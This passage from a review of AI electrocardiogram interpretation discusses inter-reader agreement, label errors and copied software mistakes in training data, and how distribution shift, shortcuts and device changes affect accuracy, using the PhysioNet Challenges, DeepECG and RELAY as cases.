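### How far cardiologists agree

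Raw agreement makes readers look more consistent than they are when a finding is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, two cardiologists classified each of 1,843 recordings as atrial fibrillation, not atrial fibrillation, or "cannot exclude". They gave the same answer for 1,587 recordings, or 86.1%. Given how often they used each answer, chance alone would have produced 71.6% agreement, so kappa is (0.861 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51. At least one cardiologist reported atrial fibrillation in 270 recordings, but both did in only 144.

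Stelling and colleagues use the conventional scale for kappa, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. They warn that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all the cases have the same answer. Small differences in kappa between a common and a rare finding therefore mean little.

Agreement is often higher on twelve-lead recordings. These are the kappas for the two cardiologists who first labelled CODE-test for Ribeiro and colleagues:

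| Finding | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| Left bundle branch block | 0.964 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.955 |
| Sinus tachycardia | 0.902 |
| Sinus bradycardia | 0.844 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.831 |
| First-degree AV block | 0.741 |

Both cardiologists could see the Glasgow program's measurements, which probably raised their agreement. They still agreed least on first-degree AV block, although the PR interval that defines it was on the screen. They may have disagreed about whether to trust the program's measurement of a small P wave.

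Those six findings leave out the ones that readers tend to dispute most. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians agreed on 222 ECGs and differed on 88. In 34 of the 88, at least one physician missed an ST-segment or T-wave abnormality, and in 16 at least one wrongly reported such an abnormality. The next most common miss was an abnormal axis, in 11. In *Diagnosis of right bundle branch block*, six doctors assessed ECGs from 160 patients and agreed better on complete than on incomplete block.

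Observers also have difficulty agreeing on borderline cases. *Inter-observer agreement in athletes ECG interpretation using the recent international recommendations* compared three observers in pairs. Agreement (kappa) was 0.86 to 1.00 for abnormal findings and 0.49 to 0.75 for borderline ones. The lowest kappa has a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.92, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Readers can disagree even about bundle branch block if they use the label differently. Li and colleagues had three cardiologists agree on labels for 523 recordings, then compared those labels with the readings of four others. The four had an average F1 of 0.83 for sinus tachycardia and 0.80 for atrial fibrillation, but only 0.37 for left bundle branch block. Their average specificity for that block was 93.2%, which means about 35 false positives per reader, while only 11 recordings had the block according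 to the agreed labels. At least one of the four probably applied the label more broadly than the first three did.

For CODE-II-test, the cardiologists agreed on the complete list of findings in 74.4% of the 8,475 recordings, and the rest were labelled by majority rule. One cardiologist, who read 8,368 of the recordings, had a pooled F1 of 0.869 against the final labels, even though those readings had helped to set the labels. Abreu and colleagues' network scored 0.706. Many papers give no such figures. *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices*, a review, found that studies with cardiologist-annotated data did not report how well the annotators agreed.

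### Wrong labels that researchers have found

CODE provides some of the largest counts of suspect labels. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the diagnoses extracted from doctors' reports with the Glasgow program's readings and measurements. They accepted a diagnosis when the report and at least one of two automatic readings agreed, and used further rules for the remainder. Among other things, they rejected diagnoses from the reports that contradicted a measurement:

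| Diagnosis in the report | Reason for rejection | Rejected | Final labels in the dataset |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right bundle branch block | QRS under 115 ms | 9,313 | 63,528 |
| Left bundle branch block | QRS under 115 ms | 8,260 | 39,842 |
| Sinus tachycardia | Heart rate under 100 | 8,376 | 49,872 |
| Sinus bradycardia | Heart rate over 50 | 7,361 | 37,949 |

The rejected diagnoses equal 15% to 21% of the labels that remained. Not all of them are cardiologists' mistakes, because the extraction program may have misread the report, the measurement may have been wrong, or the doctor may have used 60 beats per minute as the limit for bradycardia. Medical students supervised by a cardiologist spent several months reviewing another 34,512 recordings by hand because the rules could not settle them. Ribeiro and colleagues improved the labels and the network's design at the same time, so their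 results do not show how much the corrections alone changed its accuracy.

Less is known about errors in PTB-XL. Wagner and colleagues had another cardiologist review a random sample of the test recordings. They report that this review confirmed the labels, but they don't give the sample size. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) removed suspect labels from PTB-XL and retrained its model, but those labels described signal noise. Neither paper gives an error rate for the diagnoses.

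Combining datasets can introduce errors. The organisers of a 2020 competition merged five collections, including PTB-XL, and translated their labels into SNOMED codes, a standard medical vocabulary. *Self-supervised representation learning from 12-lead ECG data* (2021) notes that this inevitably made some labels ambiguous, because the original readers had chosen diagnoses from different lists.

### Copying the old software's mistakes

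When doctors edit a machine's reading and leave some of its errors in place, those errors become labels. A network can then learn the errors in training and be marked correct for repeating them in testing. False reports of infarction are a likely example, since they are among the statements doctors most often delete from 12SL's readings.

When doctors correct only some of the software's errors, the resulting labels can still favour a network that copies the software over a more accurate one. Suppose 50 patients in a collection have an infarct. The software reports all 50 and wrongly reports 50 more, and busy doctors delete 20 of the false reports. The labels now contain 80 infarcts, of which 30 are false. Against these labels, a network that copies the software exactly finds all 80 and raises 20 apparent false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. A network that is always right finds 50 of the 80, for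 an F1 of 0.77. Against the true diagnoses, the copy would score 0.67 and the accurate network 1.00.

Some recent projects rely even more on machine output. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 719,828 training reports from automatic measurements, without giving it the ECGs. The project also tested its system against labels from other datasets, including CODE-test. Cardiologists decided the CODE-test labels, which makes them a sounder check than more machine reports. *ECG-Image-Database* (2024) relabelled 1,000 recordings from Emory with the latest version of 12SL. This made the labels consistent, but they still depended on the software.

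Lewis and colleagues tested directly how much the source of the text matters. They pretrained the same network separately on five types of report and then trained a linear layer for each of 127 findings and diseases. These are some of the AUROCs for the two types of ECG report:

| Finding | Machine reports | Cardiologists' reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of all groups | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| Anterior infarct | 0.969 | 0.972 |
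| Inferior infarct | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| Enlarged left atrium | 0.872 | 0.897 |
| Sinus arrhythmia | 0.898 | 0.941 |

Machine reports were almost as useful as cardiologists' reports for pretraining, even for infarction, where doctors often correct the software. There are two likely reasons. The cardiologists were editing machine reports, so the two sets share much of their text. The linear layer also learned from the labels of the test datasets, so errors in the pretraining text were not necessarily repeated in the final output. The experiment therefore does not show that a network trained to produce the machine's statements would be equally accurate.

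Pretraining on chest X-ray reports gave AUROCs of 0.957 for anterior and 0.939 for inferior infarct. A radiologist's description of an X-ray is unlikely to repeat the ECG software's mistakes, so using text from other tests may partly reduce the reliance on diagnoses produced by that software.

### How an imperfect reference distorts a score

A reference standard can also make a good system look worse than it is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recordings truly have a finding. The reference catches 95% of them and wrongly labels 1% of the rest:

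| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly present | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Truly absent | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

A perfect system would flag all 200 true cases and nothing else. Only 190 of these are among the 288 recordings that the reference marks as positive, so the system's measured sensitivity would be 66%, even though all 98 apparent misses are errors in the reference. A network that reproduced the reference exactly would score 100%, although about a third of its flags would be false.

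Two readers with the error rates in this example, making mistakes independently, would have a kappa of about 0.62. That is higher than the cardiologists reached on single-lead recordings, so this reference is not unusually poor. The perfect system's apparent sensitivity is low mainly because the finding is rare. If 2,000 of the 10,000 recordings had the finding, the same reference would mark 1,900 true and 80 false cases, and the system's apparent sensitivity would be 96%.

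A wrong reference label lowers a system's score if the system gives the correct diagnosis, and raises it if the system makes the same error. A published sensitivity could therefore be too low or too high, and readers cannot tell which without knowing how the labels were made.

### Can a large training set cancel out the errors?

Random errors in the training labels largely average out over millions of recordings. This may be why the networks in the Belgian comparison outperformed 12SL after learning from its labels. With the error rates in the example above, a network would learn to score clearly positive recordings at about 0.95 and clearly negative ones at about 0.01, so any threshold between these values would separate them.

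*Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* distinguishes random errors, which a tired annotator might make, from errors that depend on the class, as when an annotator misunderstands a definition. Class-dependent errors do not average out. If the software calls a harmless variant an infarct every time and doctors leave the statement in place, the network learns to give that variant a high score for infarct, and training on more recordings from the same source only raises the score.

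Experiments with artificial label errors can miss this problem. *Identifying the Mislabeled Training Samples of ECG Signals using Machine Learning* (2017) assumed that all the labels in an older heartbeat dataset were correct, then changed 5% to 40% of the training labels but did not change the test labels. A method that finds these artificial errors may still miss those that rule-based software makes consistently.

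Abreu and colleagues argue that label quality may matter more than dataset size. Their network, pretrained on CODE-II, beat HuBERT-ECG on PTB-XL and CPSC2018, although HuBERT-ECG was trained on more than three times as many recordings. This is weak evidence for their argument, because HuBERT-ECG was pretrained without diagnostic labels and the two networks also differ in design.

Averaging over more recordings does not correct for label errors in the test set, even when the errors are random. With 100,000 recordings instead of 10,000, the perfect system in the example would match 1,900 of 2,880 labels, which is still 66%. The confidence interval would be narrower, but around the wrong value. Careful labelling by independent experts reduces the error, but its cost keeps test sets small. Berger and colleagues count 13 labels with fewer than ten positive recordings in the standard PTB-XL test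 set. For each of these, one recording wrongly labelled positive would lower a perfect system's apparent sensitivity by more than ten percentage points.

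## Does accuracy hold in other hospitals, on other machines and in other patients?

For common rhythm and conduction findings, accuracy usually holds up well in other hospitals if the network receives recordings in the same form as its training data. It holds up less well for infarction and ischaemia, and it can fall sharply when a network built for twelve leads receives only one. There is little evidence on particular groups of patients. DeepECG, a Canadian study with eleven outside datasets, gives only upper limits for the differences by sex and age, and reports no results by ethnicity or for children.

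### What changes from one hospital to the next

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. It can come from the signal, the mix of disease, the labels or the patients.

ECG machines differ in sampling rate, filters and voltage units. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, by Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, describes a competition whose recordings had between 257 and 1,000 readings per second. If software passes a recording with 300 readings per second to a network designed for 500, each second of signal looks like 0.6 seconds. A heart rate of 70 then looks like 117, and a long PR interval of 220 milliseconds looks like a normal one of 132. Resampling the recording to 500 readings per second first prevents this error. A network may work equally well at several sampling rates and still fail if the software doesn't supply the recording's rate.

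Interference also varies from place to place. *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings from Montreal with those of UK Biobank, a large British health study. The British recordings had a peak at 50 Hz, the frequency of Britain's mains current, and much more signal below 1 Hz, which the researchers attribute to patients moving.

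The mix of disease can change a network's sensitivity even if everything else stays the same. Suppose a network detects 95% of large infarcts and 50% of small ones. Its sensitivity is 86% in a specialist hospital where 80% of infarcts are large, but 59% in a clinic where only 20% are large.

Labelling habits vary too. The table counts four labels in three of the datasets that Perez Alday and colleagues combined.

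| Label | China, 6,877 recordings | Germany, 21,837 recordings | Georgia (USA), 10,344 recordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-degree AV block | 722 (10.5%) | 797 (3.6%) | 769 (7.4%) |
| Left axis deviation | 0 | 5,146 (23.6%) | 940 (9.1%) |
| Long QT interval | 0 | 118 (0.5%) | 1,391 (13.4%) |
| Sinus rhythm (normal origin) | 918 (13.3%) | 18,092 (82.9%) | 1,752 (16.9%) |

Differences between patients cannot explain all of this. Left axis deviation is too common for almost 7,000 Chinese recordings to contain none, so the annotators there presumably did not record it. Most hospital patients are in sinus rhythm, yet only 17% of the Georgia recordings are labelled as sinus rhythm, perhaps because doctors there used the label mainly when they had nothing else to report. A network that learned from the German labels would often be marked wrong on the Georgia recordings for correctly reporting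 sinus rhythm.

Finally, normal tracings differ between people. A heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn baby and alarming in a resting adult.

These changes usually happen together, which makes a fall in score hard to explain. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, trained a system in New York and tested it in Boston. Its AUROC barely fell, from 0.884 to 0.868, but its F1 score fell from 0.645 to 0.536. More of the Boston patients came from emergency departments (57% against 36%). A language model extracted the Boston labels from discharge notes, whereas the New York labels came from the ultrasound database. The threshold, chosen on New York patients, stayed the same. F1 depends on the threshold and on how common the condition is, so it can fall sharply even when the system ranks patients almost as well as before.

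### Recognising the machine instead of the disease

A network can score well without learning much about the heart if the recordings contain some other clue to the diagnosis, such as signs of which machine made them. Researchers call this a shortcut. At one site in PTB-XL, the German dataset, 82% of the tracings from one machine were normal, against 29% from another.

If each machine made half of the recordings, a system could ignore the heartbeat and call every tracing from the first machine normal and every tracing from the second abnormal. It would correctly classify 74% of the normal tracings and 80% of the abnormal ones, for an AUROC of 0.77. In a hospital whose two machines recorded similar patients, its AUROC would be 0.5. If the two machines' patients were swapped, it would be 0.23.

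Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, looked for this problem in 8,888 recordings from those two machines. They ran each tracing through ECGFounder, the network pretrained on 10 million recordings. From the resulting representations alone, a simple classifier could tell the machines apart with an AUROC of 0.96, even among recordings with the same diagnosis.

The model may encode this information without using it for diagnosis. To test whether the diagnosis depends on it, Mussabayeva and colleagues froze the encoder and trained two linear output layers to recognise normal tracings. They trained the first layer on the recordings as they were, and the second on the same recordings weighted to remove the association between machine and diagnosis. They then tested both layers on new patients, first with weights that reproduced the original association and then with weights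 that reversed it. Reversing the association lowered the first layer's AUROC by 0.023 more than the second's.

This dependence is real but modest, because few hospitals would completely reverse the connection between diagnosis and machine. The researchers eliminated 91% of it by removing a single direction from ECGFounder's representation, which lowered AUROC by only 0.004. They found no measurable dependence on a second pair of machines, where diagnosis and machine had almost no connection.

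The repair worked less well on CLEF-Small, a network that reads one lead. The machine was harder to identify from CLEF-Small's representation than from ECGFounder's (AUROC 0.90), but CLEF-Small's diagnoses depended more on the connection (0.060). Removing one direction eliminated 63% of this dependence but lowered AUROC by 0.039, well over the researchers' limit of 0.01. That direction evidently carried information about the diagnosis as well as the machine.

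The two machines were also used in different periods and on different patients, so these networks may have recognised something other than the machine itself. An output layer that received only age, sex and year of recording, with no ECG, showed a dependence of 0.061. ECGFounder may therefore have picked up the patients' ages or the recording period rather than the electronics.

### The PhysioNet Challenges

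Developers often test a network by cross-validation. They divide the recordings into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. If they mix recordings from different hospitals before dividing them, every hospital appears in both training and testing. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) cites several studies in which cross-validation overestimated accuracy at a new source of recordings. Holding out one whole hospital at a time for testing gives a fairer estimate.

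The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenges, yearly public competitions, kept their test recordings secret. In 2020, teams received 43,101 training recordings from China, Russia, Germany and the US state of Georgia. They submitted code, which the organisers used to train the models and test them on hidden recordings. The final test used 16,630 recordings: 1,463 from the Chinese source, 5,167 from Georgia and 10,000 from an unnamed American institution that had supplied no training data.

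The scoring rule covered 27 diagnoses and gave partial credit for mistakes that would lead to similar treatment or outcomes. For each recording, every pair of a true and a reported diagnosis earns a reward between 0 and 1, divided by the number of different diagnoses in the two lists combined. The organisers add up these rewards over all recordings to get S, and then rescale:

score = (S − S_normal) / (S_perfect − S_normal)

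S_normal is the total for a program that calls every tracing normal, and S_perfect is the total for one that makes no mistakes. Suppose every patient has atrial fibrillation alone, and a network always reports atrial flutter, a related rhythm. The reward for this pair is 0.5, which is divided by two because the true and reported lists together contain two diagnoses, so each recording adds 0.25 to the total. Calling the tracing normal would add 0.1, and the right answer would add 1. The network's score is therefore (0.25 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.17. A score can fall below zero if a program raises too many false alarms.

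Seventy entries ran on all the hidden recordings. Their scores fell by an average of 47% from the Chinese recordings to the Georgia ones, and by another 57% from Georgia to the unnamed institution, leaving less than a quarter of the original score.

Perez Alday and colleagues suggest that most teams had fitted their systems too closely to the Chinese data. This cannot fully explain the first fall, because the public data contained almost equal numbers of recordings from the two sources (10,330 and 10,344). The Chinese test also had fewer diagnoses, and they were more evenly distributed, so it was probably easier.

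The second fall is better evidence of distribution shift. Age and sex can hardly have caused it, because patients averaged 60.5 years old in Georgia and 63.0 at the unnamed institution, and just over half at both were men. The likely causes are differences in signal, disease mix and labels, but the published results do not separate their effects. Some entries failed to run on the unnamed institution's recordings because of the sampling rate. The percentages also overstate the loss of accuracy in the ordinary sense, because an entry that called everyone normal would score zero on this scale.

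The leading entries' scores fell less than average. The second-placed network scored 0.684 in cross-validation on the public recordings and 0.520 on the full hidden test, a fall of 24%. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* describes the twelfth-placed entry, whose score fell by 30%, from 0.426 on a small hidden validation set to 0.298 on the full test. Both percentages probably understate the fall at the unnamed institution, because the full test also included the two familiar sources.

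The 2021 Challenge was larger and also tested whether systems could work with fewer leads. Reyna, Sadr and colleagues assembled 131,149 recordings for it, according to *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ecgs* (2022). Teams received more than 88,000 of them, and 36,266 were used for the final test, as *Advancing ECG Diagnosis Using Reinforcement Learning on Global Waveform Variations* (2024) reports. The hidden data again included recordings from an undisclosed American source, and this time also from the University of Michigan (*Automatic Multi-Label ECG Classification with Category Imbalance and Cost-Sensitive Thresholding*).

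The fifth-placed team in 2021 scored 0.52. *Automatic ECG classification and label quality in training data* reports that the team later raised its score to 0.62 on the full test set. The team had trouble translating the hospitals' labels into common codes and proposed a revised translation. Labelling differences may therefore explain some of the lost points, although the team also improved its network.

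In a more recent Challenge, held in 2025, teams had to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. Their scores depended heavily on which hospital or study supplied the test recordings. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025) reports that the median score fell from its validation level by 1.4% on new recordings from the same source, by 15% on a second source and by 64% on a third. Testing only on the second source would not have revealed the much larger fall on the third.

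### DeepECG in eleven outside datasets

DeepECG is a pair of networks from the Montreal Heart Institute that report 77 findings. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, published in the *European Heart Journal* in January, trained both on about a million of the institute's labelled recordings. DeepECG-SL, a convolutional network with 1.5 million weights, learned from these alone. DeepECG-SSL, a transformer with 90 million weights, first went through pretraining without labels on 1.9 million recordings from Montreal, Brazil and Boston. The researchers then tested the two networks on 881,403 recordings from seven other hospitals and four public or research datasets. These are the AUROCs:

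| Findings and network | Montreal Heart Institute | Seven other hospitals | Four public or research datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 77, DeepECG-SL | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| All 77, DeepECG-SSL | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| Infarction and ischaemia, DeepECG-SL | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.867 |
| Infarction and ischaemia, DeepECG-SSL | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |

The journal version confirms the accuracy figures in the 2025 preprint, on an internal test set that grew from 156,721 to 287,039 recordings. The journal published an erratum in May 2026.

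The first two rows are pooled averages, which can be high partly because some findings are much more common than others. They obscure considerable variation between diagnoses. The AUROC was above 0.90 for 76% of the 77 diagnoses and 0.90 or lower for about 18.

Accuracy fell most clearly for infarction and ischaemia. For DeepECG-SL, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose about eightfold, from 1.6% on internal test data to 13.3% on the public data. In the preprint, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues suggest that public datasets contain fewer acute cases, which tend to be easier to see. This is plausible for UK Biobank, whose volunteers attended for a research scan, not for chest pain. Differences in labelling may also have contributed, because the researchers had to convert each dataset's own terms into their 77 findings.

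#### What standardising the signal achieved

DeepECG at first did poorly on outside recordings, so its developers added three automatic steps. The software first filters out the signal below 1 Hz if it is about ten times stronger than the signal between 1 and 30 Hz. It then flattens narrow peaks of interference, such as those from mains current. Finally, it rescales the voltages to match the range of the Montreal recordings.

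After the correction, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.988 on UK Biobank and from 0.828 to 0.995 on a Canadian study of ageing. The preprint and the journal version report the same figures. The original scores were inflated, because pooling raises the AUROC of a weak system. PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG did not need the correction, because their frequencies already resembled those in the training data.

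Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues attribute the original failure to interference and drift that the network had not learned to ignore, but their results suggest that the voltage scale was another cause. The Montreal figure also rose, from 0.741 to 0.992, although the only change they describe for those recordings was expressing the voltages in millivolts. If that description is complete, the wrong scale alone explains the low Montreal figure, and correcting it may explain much of the improvement elsewhere. A hospital could make the same mistake by exporting its recordings in a different unit.

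The filter may also distort the ST segment, one of the slowest parts of the heartbeat, because a high-pass filter removes slow changes. To protect this segment, the US standard for ECG machines limits the cut-off for filters of this type to 0.67 Hz, but DeepECG uses 1 Hz. The higher cut-off could have contributed to the poor results for ischaemia on public data, but the paper does not test this.

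#### Labels from text, and hospitals close to home

The labels come from the wording of ECG reports. Two cardiologists matched 10,075 different diagnostic statements to the 77 findings, looking at an example tracing for each, and a third settled disagreements. The developers then trained a language model on these statements, in French and English, and used it to label the recordings from all seven outside hospitals and the Canadian ageing study. The language model's AUROC was above 0.999 for every finding except one. This measures how well it identifies findings from a report's wording, not whether the report was right. If the reports at several hospitals share the same errors, testing at more of those hospitals will not reveal them.

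The test sites were also less varied than one might expect from their number. All seven hospitals are in Canada or the United States. Two are in Montreal, where the network was developed, and they supplied 278,776 of the 507,538 hospital recordings (55%). The only datasets from outside North America, UK Biobank and PTB-XL, make up 9% of all external recordings. DeepECG-SSL had also been pretrained on 70% of the Boston dataset, so that dataset was not fully external for it, although the pretraining used no labels and none of the test patients.

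A privacy test in the same paper also suggests that the datasets differ. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained a classifier to tell, from DeepECG's 77 output scores alone, whether a recording belonged to the training set. It did poorly when the recordings from outside the training set also came from Montreal (AUROC below 0.6), but well when they came from Boston or UK Biobank (above 0.95). The classifier was therefore distinguishing between datasets rather than identifying individual patients. The differences it detected could be real differences in disease as well as differences in signal.

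### Sex, age, ethnicity, children and pacemakers

The preprint and journal versions of DeepECG give different limits for how much the network's performance varies by sex and age. In the preprint, sensitivity and the false positive rate (the share of absent findings that the network wrongly reports as present) each differ by less than 0.01. In the journal version, the limits are 0.1 for sensitivity and 0.02 for the false positive rate. Both versions call the differences minimal.

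The new limits still allow differences large enough to matter. With a difference of just under 0.1, the network could detect 90% of findings in one group and about 80% in another, missing about twice as many in the second group. A difference of 0.02 in the false positive rate also matters because the network checks each recording for 77 findings. If a patient has three of them, the other 74 are absent, so the higher rate would add about 1.5 false findings per recording (0.02 × 74).

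Even a difference below 0.01 could hide a serious problem, because Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues pooled all 77 findings. Suppose men and women each have 10,000 findings in a test set, of which 200 are infarcts. The network detects 95% of the other findings in both sexes, but 90% of the infarcts in men and only 70% in women:

| | Other findings detected | Infarcts detected | Total detected | Pooled sensitivity |
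|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 9,310 of 9,800 | 180 of 200 | 9,490 of 10,000 | 94.9% |
| Women | 9,310 of 9,800 | 140 of 200 | 9,450 of 10,000 | 94.5% |

The pooled gap is 0.004, while the gap for infarcts is 0.20. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, for example if the network misses more infarcts in women and more conduction problems in men. To find such gaps, researchers have to report results for each important finding separately in each group, with the number of cases.

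A gap by sex or age could have several causes. Women made up 44% of the patients in DeepECG's labelled training data, so a shortage of women is unlikely to be the main one. But normal limits differ by sex. Women tend to have longer QT intervals and smaller QRS complexes than men, so a threshold that suits one sex may suit the other less well. Older patients more often have several abnormalities at once, and one can obscure another. The DeepECG researchers used Montreal patients to set one threshold per finding for everybody, so any difference between groups in the model's scores would lead to different error rates.

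Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues did not analyse DeepECG's performance by ethnicity, and say that the networks need testing in more diverse populations. Perez Alday and colleagues expected racial differences in performance, but could not measure them because the populations in their datasets did not match. Zhou and colleagues tested their system for detecting low ejection fraction in separate racial and ethnic groups, and conclude that it outperformed an existing network across those groups. This comparison does not establish that the system is equally accurate in every group, because it could outperform the existing network in all of them and still be much less accurate in one than in another.

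Accuracy could differ between ethnic groups for more than one reason. If a hospital's Black patients arrive later in the course of a disease, their mix of mild and severe cases will differ from that of other patients. Some normal ECG variants are also more common in some groups than in others. For instance, doctors who screen athletes accept a certain pattern of raised ST segments and inverted T waves in the front chest leads as normal in Black athletes but investigate it in white ones. A network trained on few examples of this pattern may report it as ischaemia.

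A child's normal ECG differs from an adult's and changes as the child grows. Young children have faster heart rates and shorter PR intervals than adults, and inverted T waves in the right-hand chest leads are normal for years. A network trained on adults could report abnormalities in a healthy child, or miss a PR interval that is long for a three-year-old but normal for an adult. Neither the 2020 Challenge nor DeepECG gives separate results for children, so it is unknown how much the accuracy of these systems differs between children and adults. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues say that use in children would need separate validation, and several of their large outside datasets consist mainly of adults aged 45 to 85.

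When a pacemaker stimulates the ventricles, the QRS complex widens and the ST segment and T wave change, much as in left bundle branch block, so signs of infarction are harder to see. The pacing spike lasts only about half a millisecond, so a recording with 500 readings per second, or one every two milliseconds, can miss it entirely.

A network that recognises a paced rhythm accurately, as with the 98% sensitivity in the Belgian comparison, may still misread the rest of a paced tracing. Checking this would require separate results for each finding in people with pacemakers, but some developers leave these patients out. In *Multi-Center Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Model*, Pfeifer, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a system that estimates the risk of future atrial fibrillation in 4,017 people at three sites. They excluded anyone who had used a pacemaker or defibrillator,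 so their result cannot support using the system in those patients.

### From hospital machines to portable devices

Handheld recorders, watches and adhesive patches usually record one or two leads. In the 2021 Challenge, scores changed by less than 2% between twelve leads and two, but this result may not apply to such devices. The teams knew in advance which leads they would get and trained systems for them, and the test recordings came from hospital machines, with the other leads removed afterwards. The Challenge also scored only 30 conditions that doctors define by the ECG itself.

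Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, tested seven published networks, including ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA and HuBERT-ECG, on recordings from real devices, including a handheld recorder and a patch. They fine-tuned each network on twelve-lead hospital recordings, then tested it without retraining it on recordings from those devices. Six of the seven need all their input channels, so the researchers filled the missing leads with zeros. They put the handheld recorder's signal in the lead I channel. The patch's signal matched no standard lead, so they tried it in each channel in turn and averaged the results.

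| Network | AUROC, handheld recorder | AUROC, adhesive patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| RELAY | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.612 | 0.572 |
| ECG-CPC | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ST-MEM | 0.499 | 0.671 |
| MERL | 0.635 | 0.481 |
| ECGFM-KED | 0.413 | 0.493 |

Several of these results are no better than chance, even though the labels were mostly basic ones, such as normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation. ECGFounder's AUROC on the patch recordings varied with the channel, from 0.516 in aVR to 0.739 in V1, and a user without labelled recordings could not know which channel to choose. Good results on twelve leads did not guarantee good results on the devices. ECG-CPC had the best average of the seven models on hospital recordings but came fifth on both devices.

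RELAY, at the top of the table, is Coppola and colleagues' own network. It cuts each available lead into short segments and treats them as points in a graph, linking segments that are close in time or come from different leads at the same moment. A missing lead makes the graph smaller, and RELAY does not need the leads to be labelled. During pretraining on 9.2 million hospital recordings, the researchers also removed leads at random, so the network learned to work with those that remained.

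Two experiments support this explanation of RELAY's success. Filling the missing leads with zeros instead of leaving them out lowered its AUROC by 0.056 to 0.064. Pretraining without the random removal of leads lowered it by 0.018 to 0.039. A working electrode does not produce a flat line at zero, so it is not surprising that a network that has only seen complete recordings performs worse when given one.

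RELAY still loses accuracy when it has fewer leads. In 24 classification tests on hospital recordings, cutting the input to one or two leads lowered its average AUROC by 0.077 to 0.130, compared with 0.119 to 0.199 for the best of the other networks. On the handheld recorder, ECG-JEPA was slightly better than RELAY at detecting atrial fibrillation (0.876 against 0.861), and RELAY's higher average came from recognising normal rhythm (0.890 against 0.740). Both device datasets cover only rhythm and premature beats, so they provide no evidence on infarction, where missing leads reduce accuracy most.

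### Which remedies work?

Standardising the signal takes little effort, needs no new labels and can make an otherwise useless network usable. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues found that two other networks, ECGFounder and ECG-FM, also did better on the team's datasets after the recordings were resampled to 500 readings per second. But standardisation corrects only the signal. DeepECG's AUROC of 0.867 for infarction and ischaemia on public data was measured after standardisation, so the remaining errors there probably need a different remedy.

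The evidence for training on more varied data is limited. Perez Alday and colleagues concluded from the 2020 Challenge that developers should train on several sources, but their results do not test this directly. DeepECG allows a rough comparison between a network trained on recordings from a single hospital and one also trained on unlabelled recordings from Brazil and Boston. Their pooled AUROCs outside Montreal differed by no more than 0.001. However, the networks had different designs and both were trained on labels from Montreal, so labelled recordings from several hospitals might still help. Randomly removing leads during training, as in RELAY, is another way to vary the data, and it has a measured benefit.

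Some developers have tried to reduce networks' reliance on where a recording came from. According to PhysioNet's *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, the fifth-placed entry in the 2020 challenge used adversarial training across sources. In the usual version of this method, a second network is trained to predict the source from the first network's representation of the ECG, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. The entry's rank does not show how much the method contributed.

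Removing everything that identifies a hospital can also remove information about its patients' diseases. Mussabayeva and colleagues found that, on PTB-XL, the method whose representations held almost no information about the recording site did worst at new sites, while ECGFounder, whose representations held some of the most, did well. Their more selective repair worked for ECGFounder but failed for CLEF-Small, so a developer would have to test it on each network.

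Local fine-tuning adapts the network to a hospital's machines, patients and labels all at once. Even a hospital with a modest archive can do this if it starts from a pretrained network. In DeepECG's experiments, pretraining made no difference when at least 10% of the million training recordings were available, but raised the AUROC by 0.09 when only 1% were.

The improvement may not carry over to other hospitals. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues fine-tuned ECGFounder and ECG-FM in Montreal to predict atrial fibrillation over the next five years, and compared them with two networks of their own, including DeepECG-SSL. All four had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74 in Montreal, but they differed widely in Boston, where DeepECG-SSL scored 0.715 and the other three scored 0.711, 0.62 and 0.573. However, this task was prediction rather than ordinary ECG reading, and DeepECG-SSL had the advantage of pretraining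 on other Boston recordings.

Fine-tuning also trains the network to reproduce the hospital's reporting habits, good and bad, including any false diagnoses of infarction that its doctors tend to leave uncorrected. The network can learn new shortcuts too. If a hospital records its emergency patients on one machine, the network can learn to link that machine with emergencies, and the link will no longer hold once the hospital moves the machine. Testing the network on independently labelled recordings from more than one machine would catch both problems.

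## When should a doctor believe a flagged finding?

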